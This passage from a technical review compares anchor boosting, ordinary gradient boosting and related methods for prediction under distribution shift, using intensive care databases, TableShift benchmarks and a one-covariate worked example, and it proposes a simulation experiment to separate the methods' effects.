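For lactate and circulatory failure, only some databases improved, often the three dissimilar ones.

To judge whether a 1% gain matters, Londschien and colleagues ask how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally accurate model from scratch. For creatinine, a good choice of γ roughly doubled this number for MIMIC-III with boosting, and for eICU, SICdb and Zigong with the linear model. A small percentage gain can therefore be equivalent to data from many patients. But on PICdb, where the percentage gain was largest, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match either anchor model. The imported model fits PICdb's patients poorly because they are children, whose average log creatinine was −0.38, compared with 0.05 to 0.27 in the other databases.

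A hospital with some outcomes of its own can also refit the imported model. For boosting, refitting keeps each tree's splits and moves the leaf values towards the local data. With very few local patients, the imported model works best unchanged. With more, refitting works best, and with more still, a model trained only on local data does. For the core databases other than SICdb, the imported model performed about as well as a model trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and external data stopped helping at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients.

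The gains in the table depend on a good γ, which is hard to find without outcomes from the target hospital. Cross-validation that leaves out one database at a time typically selected a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the dissimilar ones. Choosing γ by the largest error across databases doesn't work well either, because some databases are harder to predict. The linear theory assumes equal noise everywhere, but these differences in difficulty were much larger than the effect of the penalty. In the linear model, the best γ also fell about tenfold when ordinary regularisation became ten times stronger, and Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this.

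Londschien and colleagues also tried other exogenous variables, including hospital ward, year of admission, type of insurance and diagnosis codes. Doctors typically assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so these codes can depend on the outcome and violate the theory's assumptions. The penalty still improved predictions for some databases, and they conclude that the method is robust to some violations. But because the penalty can help even where the theory does not apply, it is less certain that the gains arise in the way the theory describes.

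### The argument for ordinary boosting

Abbavaram and colleagues study a different kind of shift, in which an environment label E, such as a hospital or a state, changes the distribution of H, a hidden confounder of X and Y. So E is not exogenous in the sense used so far.

Their definition uses mutual information. I(A; B | C) measures how much B reduces the uncertainty about A when C is already known, and it is zero if A and B are independent given C. A prediction Ŷ is α-predictive sufficient if

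I(Y − Ŷ; E | Ŷ) ≤ α.

With α = 0, people with the same prediction have the same distribution of errors in every environment. An invariant function need not have this property. In the one-covariate example, the causal function's residual has the same distribution at every Z, but among people with the same X, those with a lower Z have a higher V and so a higher residual on average.

The main theorem says that boosting on the pooled data, without environment labels, produces an α-predictive sufficient prediction after at most

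T = (I(Y; X, E) − I(Y; Ŷ0) − α) / m

rounds. Ŷ0 is the starting prediction, and m is the least information about Y that any round adds. A corollary says that enough rounds also reduce the uncertainty about H below a chosen level, provided that the predictions retain enough of the information about H.

The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about m. Every tree is a function of X, so all the trees together cannot contain more information about Y than X does. The assumption can therefore hold for T rounds only if I(Y; E | X) ≤ α. When α is small, this means the environment label adds almost no information about Y once X is known, which is plausible if the covariates reveal the confounder well. If they don't, the theorem gives no guarantee for small α.

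The experiments use simulated data, California house prices and the 20 Newsgroups text collection, with the boosting programs XGBoost and CatBoost. According to an online summary of Abbavaram and colleagues' work, the leaves of the more accurate models in simulations formed groups that matched the values of H. This is good evidence that the trees use information about H, but it is not very surprising, since H affects X and trees split on X. On the housing data, which had an artificially induced shift, CatBoost had a mean squared error of 0.29 and XGBoost 0.31. The estimated I(Y − Ŷ; E | Ŷ) was 0.00 for both, so it cannot explain the difference in error. The summary lists no comparison with specialised robust methods.

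*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, makes such a comparison on datasets from the TableShift benchmark, with tasks such as predicting who receives food stamps in a new state. XGBoost averaged 77.0% accuracy in new environments, and an ordinary neural network averaged 73.3%. Three methods designed for distribution shift averaged 72.3% (Group DRO), 64.9% (IRM) and 63.1% (VREX). These averages are over five random settings of the tuning parameters, which may disadvantage methods that need careful tuning. None of the other methods uses an anchor penalty, an instrument or a control function.

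XGBoost's accuracy in new environments fell to 69.9% when it used only covariates that clearly affect the outcome, which fits the theory of partial invariance.

It is less clear that hidden confounding causes the shifts in these data. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden confounding from differences between environments in the distributions of X, Y, X given Y, and Y given X. Such differences can also arise when the causal function changes, for example because states have different eligibility rules. The estimates are also questionable, because the estimated I(Y; E | X) for food stamps is 2.118, but the mutual information between a yes-or-no outcome and any other variable cannot exceed 1 bit.

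### Shifts in Z and shifts in the confounder

Guarantees for shifts in Z assume that the distribution of H stays the same, so they don't cover the shifts that Abbavaram and colleagues study. A predictor that protects against one kind of shift can be worse under the other. The table shows this for the one-covariate example, with predictors of the form bX.

| Test distribution | Least squares (slope 2) | Anchor regression, γ = 3 (slope 1.5) | Causal function (slope 1) |
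|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Variance of Z rises from 1 to 9 | 11 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Mean of V rises from 0 to 3 | 12 | 23.75 | 41 |

When V rises, X rises too, and the steeper least-squares slope captures part of the resulting increase in Y. The causal function attributes none of the increase in X to V. Ordinary boosting can therefore beat invariant methods on benchmarks where the population changes, even if those methods are optimal under shifts in Z. Anchor regression can also protect against shifts in the confounder, but only if the confounder already differs across the training hospitals, as in the example where V depended on Z.

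*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) takes the opposite view of ordinary boosting, arguing that its flexibility makes it prone to fitting patterns that come from confounding. The proposed method doesn't use an exogenous variable, but assumes that the confounder affects many covariates at once. It makes boosting learn more slowly in the directions where the covariates vary most. If the assumption holds, forecasters have another alternative to methods that need Z.

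### How much room is left

The intensive care study gives the most direct estimate of the gain from anchor boosting, because its two boosted models differ only in γ. For creatinine, a good choice of γ could have reduced the mean squared error by about 1% to 3% in five of the nine databases. This gain is worth having when it requires only a hospital label and no local outcomes are available. Once a hospital has recorded outcomes for enough of its own patients, refitting is likely to help more.

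Neither this study nor the two papers on ordinary boosting include the boosted control function of Gnecco and colleagues. It would be useful to compare it with ordinary and anchor boosting on the same splits, with the same kind of trees and equal tuning effort, choosing γ without outcomes from the target hospital. Results should be reported separately for each target, since a gain in the few hospitals that differ most could be lost in an average.

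Real data alone would not show why one method predicts better than another, because hospitals differ in both their practices and their patients. An experiment could keep the real covariates and simulate the outcomes, with a confounder whose influence on the covariates is known. Test patients could then be selected so that the distribution of either the exogenous variables Z or the confounder shifts while the other stays as it was in training. If Z helps for the reason the theory gives, anchor boosting's advantage over ordinary boosting should grow with the shift in Z and shrink or reverse when only the confounder shifts. A similar gain in both cases would suggest that the penalty works mainly as ordinary regularisation.
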